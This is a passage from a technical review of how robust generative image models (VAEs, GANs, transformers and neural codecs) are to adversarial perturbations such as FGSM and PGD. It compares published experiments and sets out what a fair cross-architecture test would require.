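σ_min is the smallest standard deviation among the latent entries. p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r when nobody attacks the image, and it must exceed one half. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations, so that 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. ‖J‖ is the overall size (Frobenius norm) of the encoder's Jacobian, which describes how strongly μ responds to changes in the pixels.

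The proof starts from the worst possible decoder, for which all the bad latent vectors lie beyond a flat boundary and the attacker pushes straight towards it along the direction with the least noise. The model stays r-robust until the latent shift reaches σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p). The encoder's Jacobian then converts this shift into a change in the pixels. The conversion treats the encoder as linear near the image, and the theory assumes that the perturbation does not affect σ.

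More noise also lowers p, which works against the extra protection that the formula seems to imply. For example, if a decoder multiplies a single latent number by a fixed slope of 2 and r = 1, the output stays within r as long as the latent number is within 0.5 of its original mean.

| Decoder slope | σ | p | Guaranteed latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 95% | 0.42 |
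| 2 | 0.5 | 68% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.85 |

The entry for σ = 0 comes directly from the slope because the formula only works when σ is above zero. For a given slope, adding noise only reduces the guarantee. The fall in p completely cancels the gain for this decoder, although Camuto and colleagues expect it to matter little when σ is small. The guarantee improves in the last row because the decoder is flatter, which is what training with more noise should achieve. Adding noise when the model is used can help a less regular decoder if the bad latent vectors lie in small regions that most random samples miss.

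Camuto and colleagues trained VAEs on handwritten digits with 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to σ, and the measured margin grew as more was added. This is good evidence that noise helps, but the models had the extra noise both in training and in use, so the experiment does not show which was responsible.

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) proves a robustness margin for VAEs with a limited Lipschitz constant, which caps how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. The size of the encoder's noise had little influence on the estimated margin compared with the choice of Lipschitz constant, which suggests that smoothness matters more than random sampling.

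### Why pixel attacks and latent attacks disagree

Two sets of experiments seem to have opposite results on whether a smoother, noisier VAE is more robust. Both use methods designed for disentanglement, where each latent entry controls a separate feature of the picture, such as hair colour.

Willetts and colleagues attacked the pixels. They penalized total correlation, a measure of how much the latent entries depend on one another. The penalty also made the encoder noisier. They tested a classifier that read the VAE's latent vectors for photographs of house numbers. An attack cut its accuracy by 57 percentage points, to 15%, with a standard VAE, and by 23 points, to 46%, with a VAE trained with the penalty.

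The penalty made reconstructions worse, although combining it with several levels of latent variables largely prevented this. In many cases, too strong a penalty weakened the protection. Willetts and colleagues attribute the gains to the noise and smoothness that the penalty produces, because they found that they generally did not come from better disentanglement.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* bypassed the encoder and used PGD to change the latent vector, with an all-black image as the target. It compared VAEs with deterministic autoencoders with the same architecture and kind of regularization. The table gives one of its robustness scores for one of the two kinds of regularization. The score is an area based on SSIM between reconstructions, and higher scores mean greater robustness.

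| Dataset | Latent entries | VAE | Deterministic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.183 | 0.203 | 11% |
| Fashion MNIST | 30 | 0.168 | 0.170 | 1% |
| CelebA | 128 | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.4% |

The deterministic model was more robust every time, but on portraits the difference was almost zero. The attack was also crude. It took ten steps of size 1 within a budget of at most 1 on the two smaller datasets, so each step could cross much of the allowed range. The results are reasonable evidence that sampling does not protect the decoder against latent attacks, but weak evidence that it makes the decoder more vulnerable.

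The same experiments showed a trade-off with disentanglement. When the weight on total correlation rose from 1 to 50, the SSIM score on handwritten digits fell from 0.084 to 0.074. The score was slightly higher at a weight of 5 than at 1, so it fell only with stronger penalties.

Both sets of results can be correct because a pixel attack passes through the encoder and a latent attack does not. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each have one pixel and one latent entry. Model A has an encoder slope of 10 and a decoder slope of 1, while model B has a slope of 2 for both.

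| Attack | Change in A's output | Change in B's output |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel moves by 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Latent entry moves by 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

Model B is more robust to the pixel attack and less robust to the latent attack.

Strong regularization could plausibly turn a model like A into one like B. It pulls the latent distributions of different images closer together, and Camuto and colleagues found that the encoder's Jacobian shrank as they increased the weight of the loss's KL term. The decoder then has to produce the same visible differences from smaller latent ones, so a latent shift of fixed size changes the output more. Measuring the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder in the same models would test this explanation.

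The pixel results apply when an attacker can only alter a photograph, while the latent results apply when an attacker can tamper with a stored or transmitted latent vector.

### Random draws in GANs and transformers

An unconditional GAN also depends on random numbers, but they are its input, the latent vector. An attacker who can supply this vector chooses the numbers. If the server draws them instead, the attacker has no vector to perturb, but the protection comes from the lack of access, not from the noise. An image-to-image GAN such as CycleGAN has no random draw to protect it.

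A text transformer samples at the output, after it has computed the probabilities for the next token. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and an attack lowers the correct one's probability from 90% to 60%. A program that always picks the most probable token is still right every time, while one that samples is now wrong 40% of the time. If the attack lowers the probability to 40%, the program that picks the most probable token is always wrong, while the one that samples is still right 40% of the time. Sampling therefore reduces the errors from an attack strong enough to change which token is most probable, but adds errors under a weaker attack.

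Small drops in per-token accuracy add up over a long text. If each of 20 tokens has a 99% chance of being right, sampling produces a flawless text 82% of the time. At 95% per token, this falls to 36%.

Sampling tokens randomly does little to hide the gradient, because an attacker can compute the loss from the next-token probabilities before sampling any tokens. It makes the rest of the text harder to control, since later tokens depend on earlier ones. But an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, and an attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 tries.

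### Noise that supports a proof

Randomized smoothing is a defence for classifiers in which noise does provide a guarantee. Camuto and colleagues adapted their proof from work on it by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If a share p of all noisy copies would receive that label, and p is more than half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

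σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. For example, σ = 0.25 and p = 99% give a radius of 0.58. In practice the program has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

The proof works because a small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it still overlaps heavily with the original. It makes no assumption about how smooth the classifier is, and the guarantee holds however well the attacker estimates gradients. However, the guarantee is modest for large images under a per-pixel budget. A radius of 0.58 covers changes of about 5/255 to every pixel of a 28 × 28 digit, but only about a third of 1/255 to every pixel of a 256 × 256 colour photograph.

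Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input, where the attacker also adds the perturbation, and the defender fixes the noise's size. A VAE adds noise after the encoder, which may already have enlarged the perturbation many times over, so the encoder's Jacobian appears in Camuto and colleagues' formula but not in the formula for smoothing. The encoder also sets the noise scale σ separately for each image, and the decoder usually receives one draw, whereas smoothing takes a vote over many. A GAN's random latent vector does not provide smoothing's guarantee because the attacker may be able to choose it, and a transformer samples tokens after the attack has changed their probabilities.

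Smoothing is harder to apply to a generator than to a classifier because images, unlike class labels, cannot be combined by majority vote. Averaging the outputs for many noisy copies of the input would tend to blur the result, while returning a single output leaves some chance of a bad one. Camuto and colleagues accept that chance, so even within their robustness margin, almost half of the reconstructions could be far from the original.

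## Whether unstable training makes GANs fragile

The argument that unstable training makes GANs fragile has three premises. The first, that GAN training is less stable than VAE and transformer training, is largely right. The second, that instability leaves a generator whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly, has little direct evidence. The third, that such a generator suffers more damage within a fixed perturbation budget, holds with qualifications.

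### What goes wrong in GAN training

A VAE or a text transformer trains on a fixed loss function, whereas a GAN's generator trains on a loss that depends on the discriminator, which is changing too. Suppose the generator is a single number g, updated to lower the product gd, and the discriminator is a single number d, updated to raise it. The balance point is g = d = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 simultaneously, their distance from that point grows by about 0.5% per step, and if they take turns, they circle it forever.

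Non-convergence means that the weights never settle. Instability is a broader term for training that diverges, oscillates or gives very different results when almost nothing in the set-up has changed. Mode collapse means that the generator produces only a few kinds of image or, in the extreme case, a single image. Yazdani, Singh and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative AI in Depth*, a survey of generative models, that adversarial training can easily lead to all three. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training.

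Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018) make the most direct comparison with VAEs in *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* They trained ten GANs and ten VAEs on handwritten digits and computed the average Jacobian of each trained generator or decoder. The results were almost indistinguishable across the VAEs but varied from run to run for the GANs.

For transformers, training stability seems to depend more on the training objective than on the architecture. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, built a GAN from two transformers, with the generator producing latent codes for a VAE's decoder. Training often diverged when they enlarged the GAN without changing other settings, although diffusion transformers tolerate this. They solved the problem by lowering the learning rate in proportion to the network's width. Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*,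 found similar instability in a GAN-style method for text-to-image models. Training collapsed when the discriminator used an ordinary transformer to judge image features, and succeeded when they limited how strongly that transformer could amplify changes in its input.

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) dispute that GANs have to be hard to train. They trained GANs on a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image and penalized the discriminator when small changes to an image sharply changed its output. Training diverged when they applied the penalty only to real images, but was stable when they applied it to generated images too. Even with stable training, the original GAN loss covered only 693 of the 1,000 kinds, while a loss that compares generated images with real ones covered them all.

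### Stable training and stable output are different things

Training stability describes how a model's weights change from one step to the next, while sensitivity describes how the trained model's output changes with its input. A GAN can train unstably and still end up insensitive to input changes, or train stably and end up sensitive to them.

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced BigGAN, whose training on ImageNet generally collapsed. They could prevent this with a strong penalty on the discriminator, but the penalty lowered the inception score by 45%. They got better images by letting training collapse late and using weights saved beforehand. An attack on a BigGAN saved this way therefore targets a model from before the collapse.

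A fully collapsed generator is the clearest counterexample to the second premise. It returns the same image for every input, so its Jacobian is zero everywhere and no input attack can change its output. It would score as perfectly robust on every measure that compares clean and attacked outputs, although it is the worst possible result of unstable training. A partially collapsed generator may return one of two images, depending on which side of a boundary the latent vector falls. It is then insensitive almost everywhere but extremely sensitive near the boundary.

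Smooth training can also produce a large Jacobian. Suppose the correct output is always 100 times the input, and a model with one weight is trained to produce it using squared error. The loss has a single minimum, and with a suitable step size the weight moves steadily to 100. Perturbing the input by 0.01 then changes the output by 1, because the task itself requires that sensitivity.

### How much damage a sharp generator allows

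A generator's Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it, with both measured as Euclidean lengths. If an attacker can change each of n input values by at most ε, the perturbation is no longer than ε√n, so

‖G(x + η) − G(x)‖₂ ≤ Kε√n

For very small perturbations, the largest singular value of the Jacobian at x can replace K. The resulting bound is first-order, so it ignores the function's curvature between x and x + η.

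Both versions give only an upper limit. A large K allows heavy damage somewhere, but perhaps not near the image under attack. A steep slope may also cover too short a distance to matter. For example, if an output value equals 0.01 · sin(1000x) and the clean input is x = 0, the slope there is 10, but the output can never move by more than 0.01. An output with a constant slope of 1 moves five times as far, by 0.05, when ε = 0.05.

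A successful attack gives a lower bound on K. Ruiz and colleagues' PGD attack on StarGAN amplified perturbations by a factor of about 24, so StarGAN's K is at least about 24. K could be large even if an attack fails.

For small budgets, the gradient is still a useful guide to how much damage an attack will do. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked eight networks that enlarge low-resolution images. For each image, they computed the gradient at 1,024 random points within 1/255 of the original and recorded the largest. The largest gradient correlated strongly with the damage that I-FGSM did at the same budget, both between networks and between images. The third premise is therefore reasonable as a tendency, but it doesn't always hold.

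### Ten runs of the same GAN

The best evidence on the second premise is Odena and colleagues' study of GANs that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained ten GANs on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and tracked the condition number of JᵀJ, where J is the generator's Jacobian. This number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is high if the image changes a lot when the latent vector moves in some directions and hardly at all in others.

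On MNIST, the condition number rose early in every run. It then stayed high or kept rising in about half of the runs and fell in the others. The four runs with the lowest condition numbers had the four best scores for image quality. Odena and colleagues drew 360 images from each generator and counted those in its rarest digit class. The correlation between this count and the logarithm of the condition number was −0.86, so badly conditioned generators tended to leave digits out.

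To test whether conditioning was a cause, they added a penalty called Jacobian Clamping. At each step, the program moves the latent vector by a distance of 1 in a random direction and applies the penalty if the image moves by less than 1 or more than 20. All ten MNIST runs then scored about as well as the best runs without the penalty, as did nine of ten on CIFAR-10. The remaining CIFAR-10 run was the only one in which the penalty failed to control the Jacobian. This is fairly good evidence that a badly behaved Jacobian contributes to poor GAN training.

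It is much weaker evidence about attacks. Odena and colleagues ran none, and the condition number is a ratio, not a size:

| Singular values of J | Condition number of JᵀJ | Largest output change per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 10 |

The second generator is perfectly conditioned and ten times as sensitive. However, Odena and colleagues note that the largest singular values on MNIST were distinctly lower in the good runs than in the bad ones. They also report that the VAE decoders seemed considerably less sensitive overall than the GAN generators. These observations support the second premise more directly than the condition number does. Both concern changes to the latent vector, so they may not apply to GANs that edit photographs.

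One of their experiments shows that a generator can lack variety without having a badly conditioned Jacobian. They trained a generator, without a discriminator, to memorize 10,000 digits, half of them copies of a single 4. Given new latent vectors, it mostly produced that 4 or something like it, yet its Jacobian was better conditioned than those of the good GANs.

### What the stabilizing methods constrain

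Spectral normalization divides each layer's weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, so that the matrix does not amplify changes in the layer's input. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato et al., 2018) proposed it to stabilize the discriminator. Applied to the discriminator, it limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes with the image, but it does not directly limit how much the image changes with the generator's input.

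*Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-forward Generative Models* (2022) notes that some GANs, including BigGAN, also use spectral normalization in the generator. This may not prevent the whole network from amplifying small input changes. Many networks add each block's input to its output, so a block can double a change even if its own layers never amplify one. Ten such blocks in sequence could enlarge a change up to 1,024 times.

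Brock and colleagues examined whether steep layers cause collapse. The largest singular value was well behaved in most of BigGAN's generator layers, but in a few, typically including the first, it grew throughout training and exploded at collapse. Training still collapsed when they limited those values. The growth may therefore be a symptom of instability, in which case a generator saved before the collapse could have inherited some of that instability. Brock and colleagues did not test whether such a generator was easier to attack.

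StyleGAN2 uses path-length regularization, which encourages steps of equal size in its intermediate latent space to change the image by equal amounts. The target amount is a running average from training, not a small fixed number, so the method makes sensitivity more even but not necessarily low. It also doesn't apply to the earlier network that converts random noise into a vector in that space.

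Jacobian Clamping tests the generator's Jacobian in a random direction, so it can miss the direction an attacker would choose. Suppose a generator has 100 latent entries, and its Jacobian has one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values equal to 1. About 95% of random steps of length 1 would change the image by less than 20 and incur no penalty, but the worst step of the same length would change it by 100.

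### Accuracy as a rival explanation

A generator may be sharp because it reproduces its training data accurately. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove this for data that fall into separate clusters. A GAN generator or VAE decoder receives latent vectors from one continuous cloud, and to leave a gap between two clusters it has to stretch the middle of that cloud across the gap very quickly. For two equal bell-shaped clusters with standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance D apart, an exact fit requires

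K ≥ σ · exp(D² / 8σ²)

With σ = 1, K must be at least 7.4 when D = 4, about 90 when D = 6 and almost 3,000 when D = 8. The result holds no matter how smoothly the model trained.

Salmona and colleagues also trained a GAN and a VAE with the same generator architecture on data with two clusters. The GAN reached a much larger K and left the gap between the clusters mostly empty, but it missed parts of the clusters. The VAE filled the gap with values that belonged to neither cluster. Using spectral normalization to hold the GAN's K to 1 made it concentrate on one cluster and drop the other, so low sensitivity was a sign of failure in this experiment.

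Something similar applies to models that restore damaged photographs. A tiny, noisy portrait could have come from many different faces. A deterministic model that returns sharp, realistic faces has to choose one, and to match the variety of real faces it must choose quite different ones for nearly identical inputs. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023) prove in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* that K must grow without limit as the outputs become both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent with the inputs. A model that returns a blurry average of the possible faces can keep K small.

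They tested this on GFPGAN, a GAN that restores faces, using I-FGSM with ε = 16/255 to make the restored faces look female. The share of faces that a separate classifier labelled female rose from 63.3% to 72.2%. It fell from 59.1% to 56.9% for RRDB, a network trained on the same data without a discriminator. The theorem applies to any training method, but all the highly realistic models in their experiments were GANs, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of realism from that of GAN training.

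Choi and colleagues come closest to a controlled test. ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure, but only ESRGAN was trained against a discriminator. Under 50 steps of I-FGSM with ε = 8/255, the PSNR between clean and attacked outputs was 9.57 dB for ESRGAN and 14.59 dB for RRDB, so ESRGAN's squared error was about three times as large. They attribute the difference to the sharp textures that GAN training encourages, because a network that adds fine detail also amplifies small perturbations.

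The gap between ESRGAN and RRDB is good evidence that training against a discriminator can make a generator more fragile, but it doesn't show that instability is the reason. A GAN that trained smoothly might show the same gap. GAN training also doesn't outweigh every other factor. 4PP-EUSR, another GAN-trained network in the study, scored 15.02, slightly better than RRDB. The networks trained without a discriminator ranged from 14.59 to 26.66, a wider spread than the difference between ESRGAN and RRDB.

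No published study appears to vary the stability of GAN training and then run FGSM or PGD on the finished generators, so the link between unstable training and fragility is an inference. Odena and colleagues' design would suit such a test because identical settings produced both good and bad runs. An experimenter could attack all ten generators with the same attack budget and compare how much their outputs change. The experimenter would also need to report how varied each generator's clean images are, since a partly collapsed generator could seem robust only because it produces similar images for different inputs.

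### Attacks on the training data

Some research on the "resilience" of GANs concerns attacks during training rather than attacks on the input of a finished generator. Rudavskyy and Miri, in *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), replaced 10% or 20% of the training images with malicious ones. Some were real images, and others came from a GAN that had trained for only an epoch or two. They used PGD to alter the images so that a discriminator would undervalue the real ones or overvalue the generated ones. Training on these images damages the generator's weights.

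The study tested four GAN variants (CGAN, AC-GAN, WGAN and WGAN-GP) on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, with 50 training runs per setting. An attack counted as successful if the attacked GAN's FID scores were clearly worse than those of both a GAN trained on clean data and one trained on bad images without the PGD step. The attack succeeded in 13 of 32 settings, including all eight for WGAN-GP, the only variant that was consistently vulnerable on both datasets. The other successes were four settings for AC-GAN and one for WGAN, with none for CGAN.

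If unstable training made GANs fragile, the ranking should have been the opposite, because WGAN-GP adds a gradient penalty meant to make training more stable. Rudavskyy and Miri suggest that its more complex loss makes it easier to mislead. Their perturbation budget of ε = 1 also allowed changes of half the pixel range (−1 to 1), far more than an attacker could hide in a photograph. Their results show how four training methods cope with corrupted data, but they can't be used to rank the finished generators under FGSM or PGD.

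## Studies that compare the architectures directly, and what a fair test needs

No published study appears to run FGSM and PGD on a GAN, a VAE and a transformer generator under the same conditions. For others to check its results, such a study would have to state what the attacker may change, which loss the attack uses, the perturbation budget, the number of steps and the measure of damage.

Two other works cover these architectures but do not compare them directly under FGSM and PGD. *Robustness and Adversarial Attacks on Generative Models* (Vasa, 2024) is presented as an empirical analysis of GANs and VAEs. Its abstract names no attack, budget, number of steps or measure and gives no results, so the abstract is not evidence about which family is more robust. The same abstract appears, with the same page numbers, as Vasa (2021). *A Survey of Vulnerabilities and Emerging Defenses in GANs,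 VAEs, and Transformers* (Pendyala and Goyal, 2027), in a proceedings volume dated 2027, covers all three families but states that it reports no experimental data.

The gap exists partly because some of the necessary attacks are new. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe their February 2026 study as the first systematic test of discrete image tokenizers, which many image-generating transformers depend on.

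### One perturbation against three kinds of generator

In the closest recent experiment, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for a single perturbation that protects a portrait from several kinds of generator at once (*Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*). They target Stable Diffusion v1.5, the face editor StarGAN v2, and a VQ-VAE (an autoencoder that rounds its encoder's output to entries in a codebook). A VQ-VAE can serve as a discrete tokenizer for a transformer, but no transformer predicts its tokens here. It also lacks the Gaussian random draw of an ordinary VAE. The experiment therefore tests neither a transformer generator nor an ordinary VAE on its own.

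Their attack, ATFS, picks an unrelated target image with a strong pattern and minimizes

Σₖ wₖ ‖Φₖ(x + δ) − Φₖ(x_target)‖²

where δ is the perturbation, wₖ is the weight given to model k, and Φₖ(x) is the list of internal features that the model computes from image x. For Stable Diffusion, the features are the output of its VAE's encoder. For StarGAN v2, they are deep activations in the generator's encoder, and for the VQ-VAE, the encoder's output. At each step, the program scales every model's gradient to length 1, adds the gradients and moves each pixel according to the sign of the sum. The budget is ε = 6/255, with 100 steps of 0.6/255, so a pixel can cross its allowed range in 20 steps.

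Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on Stable Diffusion paired first with StarGAN v2 and then with the VQ-VAE. The diffusion task was SDEdit, which adds noise to a photograph and has the model remove it in a way that makes the requested edit. The table gives MS-SSIM scores, where lower means more damage. Mist was designed to attack diffusion models, and Anti-Forgery was designed to attack GANs. PCGrad removes the part of one model's gradient that opposes another's.

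| Attack | First pair: SDEdit | First pair: StarGAN v2 | Second pair: SDEdit | Second pair: VQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8516 | 0.9989 | not given | not given |
| Mist | 0.6387 | 0.8011 | 0.6177 | 0.9194 |
| Anti-Forgery | 0.7534 | 0.5464 | not tested | not tested |
| PGD on the VQ-VAE | not tested | not tested | 0.6828 | 0.7668 |
| Sum of the gradients | 0.6812 | 0.6503 | 0.6614 | 0.7961 |
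| PCGrad | 0.6563 | 0.6204 | 0.6536 | 0.8183 |
| ATFS | 0.5122 | 0.5228 | 0.5215 | 0.7443 |

ATFS did more damage in every column than any other attack, including those designed for a single model. If all the attacks had the same budget, the specialized ones had not found the worst perturbation. Zhang and colleagues give the budget for ATFS but not for the other attacks. They also attacked all three generators with one perturbation, but they show only pictures from that test and report no scores.

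The three models in the bottom row do different tasks, so the row doesn't show which is most robust. The VQ-VAE, which looks the most robust, only has to copy a portrait, while StarGAN v2 has to alter one and SDEdit has to partly regenerate one. The attacks also target different features, and on Stable Diffusion the loss involves only the VAE's encoder, not the network that removes the noise.

The clean scores also make the comparison harder. They are meant to compare each output with the unattacked edit, so a model that always returned the same picture would score exactly 1. SDEdit scored 0.8516, probably because its random noise makes two clean runs differ. ATFS lowered SDEdit's score by 0.34 from its clean value and StarGAN v2's by 0.48, although their attacked scores are almost equal. The VQ-VAE's drop is unknown because it has no clean score.

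Even which model scores lower under attack depends on the budget. StarGAN v2 scored lower than SDEdit at 2/255 (0.592 against 0.646) and 8/255 (0.426 against 0.481), but slightly higher at 6/255. Small gaps like these may be due to chance. Mist's two scores on SDEdit should be about the same, since Mist ignores the second model in each pair, but they differ by 0.021 in MS-SSIM and 2.8 decibels in PSNR.

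### What orthogonal gradients do and do not explain

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding up the gradients works poorly because the gradients of a diffusion model and a GAN are nearly orthogonal (at right angles). The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Zhang and colleagues give an equation stating that the average cosine is near zero, but they report no measured cosines.

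We would expect any two unrelated directions to have a cosine near zero. In n dimensions, the cosine's typical size is 1/√n, which is about 0.002 for a 256 × 256 colour image.

An attack can raise two models' losses at once even when their gradients are orthogonal. Suppose both gradients have length 1. A short step of length s along one gradient raises that model's loss by s and leaves the other's unchanged. A step of the same length halfway between them raises both losses by s/√2, or 71% of s. With K models whose gradients are mutually orthogonal, each loss rises by s/√K. Under a per-pixel budget, the reduction can be smaller, and if the models respond to entirely separate pixels, one perturbation can do the maximum damage to both. A step along one model's gradient lowers another model's loss only if the cosine between the two gradients is negative.

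The scores fit this account fairly well. Summing the gradients lowered StarGAN v2's MS-SSIM by 0.349, 77% of the drop Anti-Forgery caused. On SDEdit, the drop was 80% as large as Mist's. These figures look more like two attacks sharing a budget than the "destructive interference" Zhang and colleagues describe. The agreement with 71% is only rough, though, because neither attack uses MS-SSIM as its loss.

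ATFS's advantage may come from better-aligned gradients, as proposed, but ATFS also changes the loss and makes the gradients equal in length. An experiment could separate these effects by summing the ordinary gradients after scaling them to equal length, and by measuring the cosines between the gradients under both losses.

Work on classifiers gives further reason for doubt. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the cosines between the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers were close to zero. Yet an untargeted perturbation computed on any four of the classifiers cut the fifth one's accuracy to 6% or less. The paper's explanation is that the boundaries between correct and incorrect labels line up well across the networks, even though the gradients at the clean image do not. One-step attacks computed on several classifiers worked less well,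 and the paper suggests that orthogonal gradients may be the cause. Attacks that take many small steps seem to avoid much of this problem.

Alignment still affects how often attacks transfer between models. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, eight pairs to have parallel Jacobians and eight to have orthogonal ones. The median transfer rate within a pair was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the orthogonal pairs. The two findings are compatible, because a cosine that rounds to zero may still be well above chance. For the 256 × 256 image, a cosine of 0.02 is about nine times the typical value for unrelated directions, and the attack's initial effect on the second model is greater by the same factor.

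### Perturbations that cross between families

In Zhang and colleagues' results, a perturbation made for one family of generators still partly works against another, although they call existing protections "defense silos" because they say such transfer fails. Mist lowered StarGAN v2's score by 0.198, which is 44% of the drop Anti-Forgery caused, and Anti-Forgery lowered SDEdit's score by 46% as much as Mist did. They did not test random noise of the same size, so some of this damage may not depend on the attack's direction.

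In *Safeguarding Facial Identity against Diffusion-based Face Swapping via Cascading Pathway Disruption* (2026), a perturbation made against diffusion-based face swapping also degraded two GAN-based face swappers, SimSwap and InfoSwap. Both kinds of face swapper commonly use a face-recognition network to represent identity, and whether a perturbation transfers may depend more on this shared component than on the generator's architecture.

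Transfer can also fail within a family, as it did between StarGAN and AttGAN. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) reports that protection against diffusion-based editing weakens substantially on editors that the attack did not use. An attack's effectiveness also varies between GANs. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* reports that, in tests on celebrity portraits, Anti-Forgery disrupted 100% of StarGAN's outputs, 71% of HiSD's and 17.2% of AttGAN's. Another attack disrupted more of AttGAN's outputs (89.2%) than HiSD's (70%). Transfer is therefore poor evidence about a family's robustness.

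### Image compression as a near-matched comparison

Neural image compression comes closer to a fair comparison because every model performs the same task. A codec encodes a photograph into a small file and then reconstructs the photograph from it, and designers have built codecs from most of the major generator families. In *NIC-RobustBench*, Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025) attacked ten types of codec on the same photographs. The codecs include HiFiC, which is trained against a discriminator; QRes-VAE, a hierarchical VAE; CDC, which decodes with a diffusion model; and LIC-TCM, which mixes transformer and convolutional layers.

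The next table shows how much each codec amplified the perturbation, in decibels of PSNR. A value of +10 means that the squared difference between the clean and attacked outputs is ten times that between the inputs, and a negative value means that the codec suppressed the perturbation. Each cell gives the values for three variants of the codec, which compress to different degrees. The attack maximizes the distance between the attacked photograph and its reconstruction, because this distance has a usable gradient from the start.

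| Codec | I-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| HiFiC (GAN) | 4.0, 2.3, 3.6 | 4.0, 2.2, 3.5 |
| QRes-VAE (VAE) | −1.5, −6.2, 20.1 | −1.8, −6.9, −3.9 |
| CDC (diffusion) | 8.1, 10.8, 16.8 | 5.8, 10.4, 16.3 |
| LIC-TCM (transformer and convolutional) | −1.9, −2.6, −3.5 | −2.2, −3.2, −4.7 |

All three VAE variants look more robust than every GAN variant under PGD, but one of them becomes the most fragile codec in the table under I-FGSM, with about a hundredfold amplification. PGD differs from I-FGSM mainly in its random start, so the 24-decibel gap between them suggests that PGD failed to find a strong attack, rather than that the model is robust. I-FGSM's results on that variant also varied greatly between photographs, with a standard deviation of 14.5 decibels. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that taking the sign of the gradient can weaken attacks on QRes-VAE, but both PGD and I-FGSM do this, so it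 cannot explain the gap between them.

The choice of measure can also reverse the order of the GAN and the VAE. Averaged over attacks and variants, the two codecs amplify perturbations about equally as measured by VMAF, a learned quality score (15.6 for HiFiC, the GAN, and 15.2 for QRes-VAE). But the VAE loses more accuracy in reproducing a photograph when that photograph has been attacked, dropping 9.8 points against the GAN's 6.1.

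Bychkov and colleagues conclude that generative codecs are among the most vulnerable, but note that size may be responsible. Across all the codecs, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and the effect of attacks was 0.72. They cite ELIC, a non-generative codec about the same size as QRes-VAE, which was somewhat less affected. This is only one comparison, and the division between generative and other codecs is unclear, since they describe an older codec by Ballé and colleagues, which is among the most resilient, as a form of VAE. Codecs also round their latent values when they compress a file, so these tests do not show whether a VAE's random draws help against attacks.

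*Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies six codecs and offers a narrower comparison that is easier to interpret, between one design with and without added self-attention layers. The study attacked both versions with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03 and compared the output with the original photograph. At a high quality setting, PSNR fell by 61.6% without self-attention and by 21.0% with it. At a low quality setting, the falls were almost equal, at 12.3% and 11.5%.

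Bychkov and colleagues also tested this pair and found a similar pattern. At the two highest quality settings, the version without self-attention was far more fragile on average, but at the two lowest it was slightly more robust. Self-attention seems to help this codec when the file preserves a lot of detail. If both teams used the same published weights, their agreement is weaker evidence, because a single unlucky training run could explain both results. Training can matter as much as the self-attention layers. When Zhu and colleagues trained the version without self-attention on attacked images, its loss of PSNR shrank from 61.6% to 12.3%, but it performed worse on clean photographs.

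Outside imaging, *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) applies the same 20-step PGD attack to two models that predict where road users will move: AgentFormer, a conditional VAE built from transformer layers, and Social-GAN, an older conditional GAN. The score uses the best of five predictions, so it can stay good while half of them are useless. For example, if an attack ruins each prediction with an independent probability of one half, all five fail only 3% of the time. AgentFormer is also both a VAE and a transformer, so its results do not represent either architecture alone.

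### A matched test

A fair test needs a task that uses every part of each model, such as enlarging a small portrait. An image-to-image GAN, a conditional VAE and a transformer with a discrete tokenizer can all do this, and the true large portrait is available for scoring the output when there is no attack. Copying a portrait would be unsuitable because a discrete tokenizer can do it without its transformer.

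| Control | In practice | What it lets the experimenter compare |
|---|---|---|
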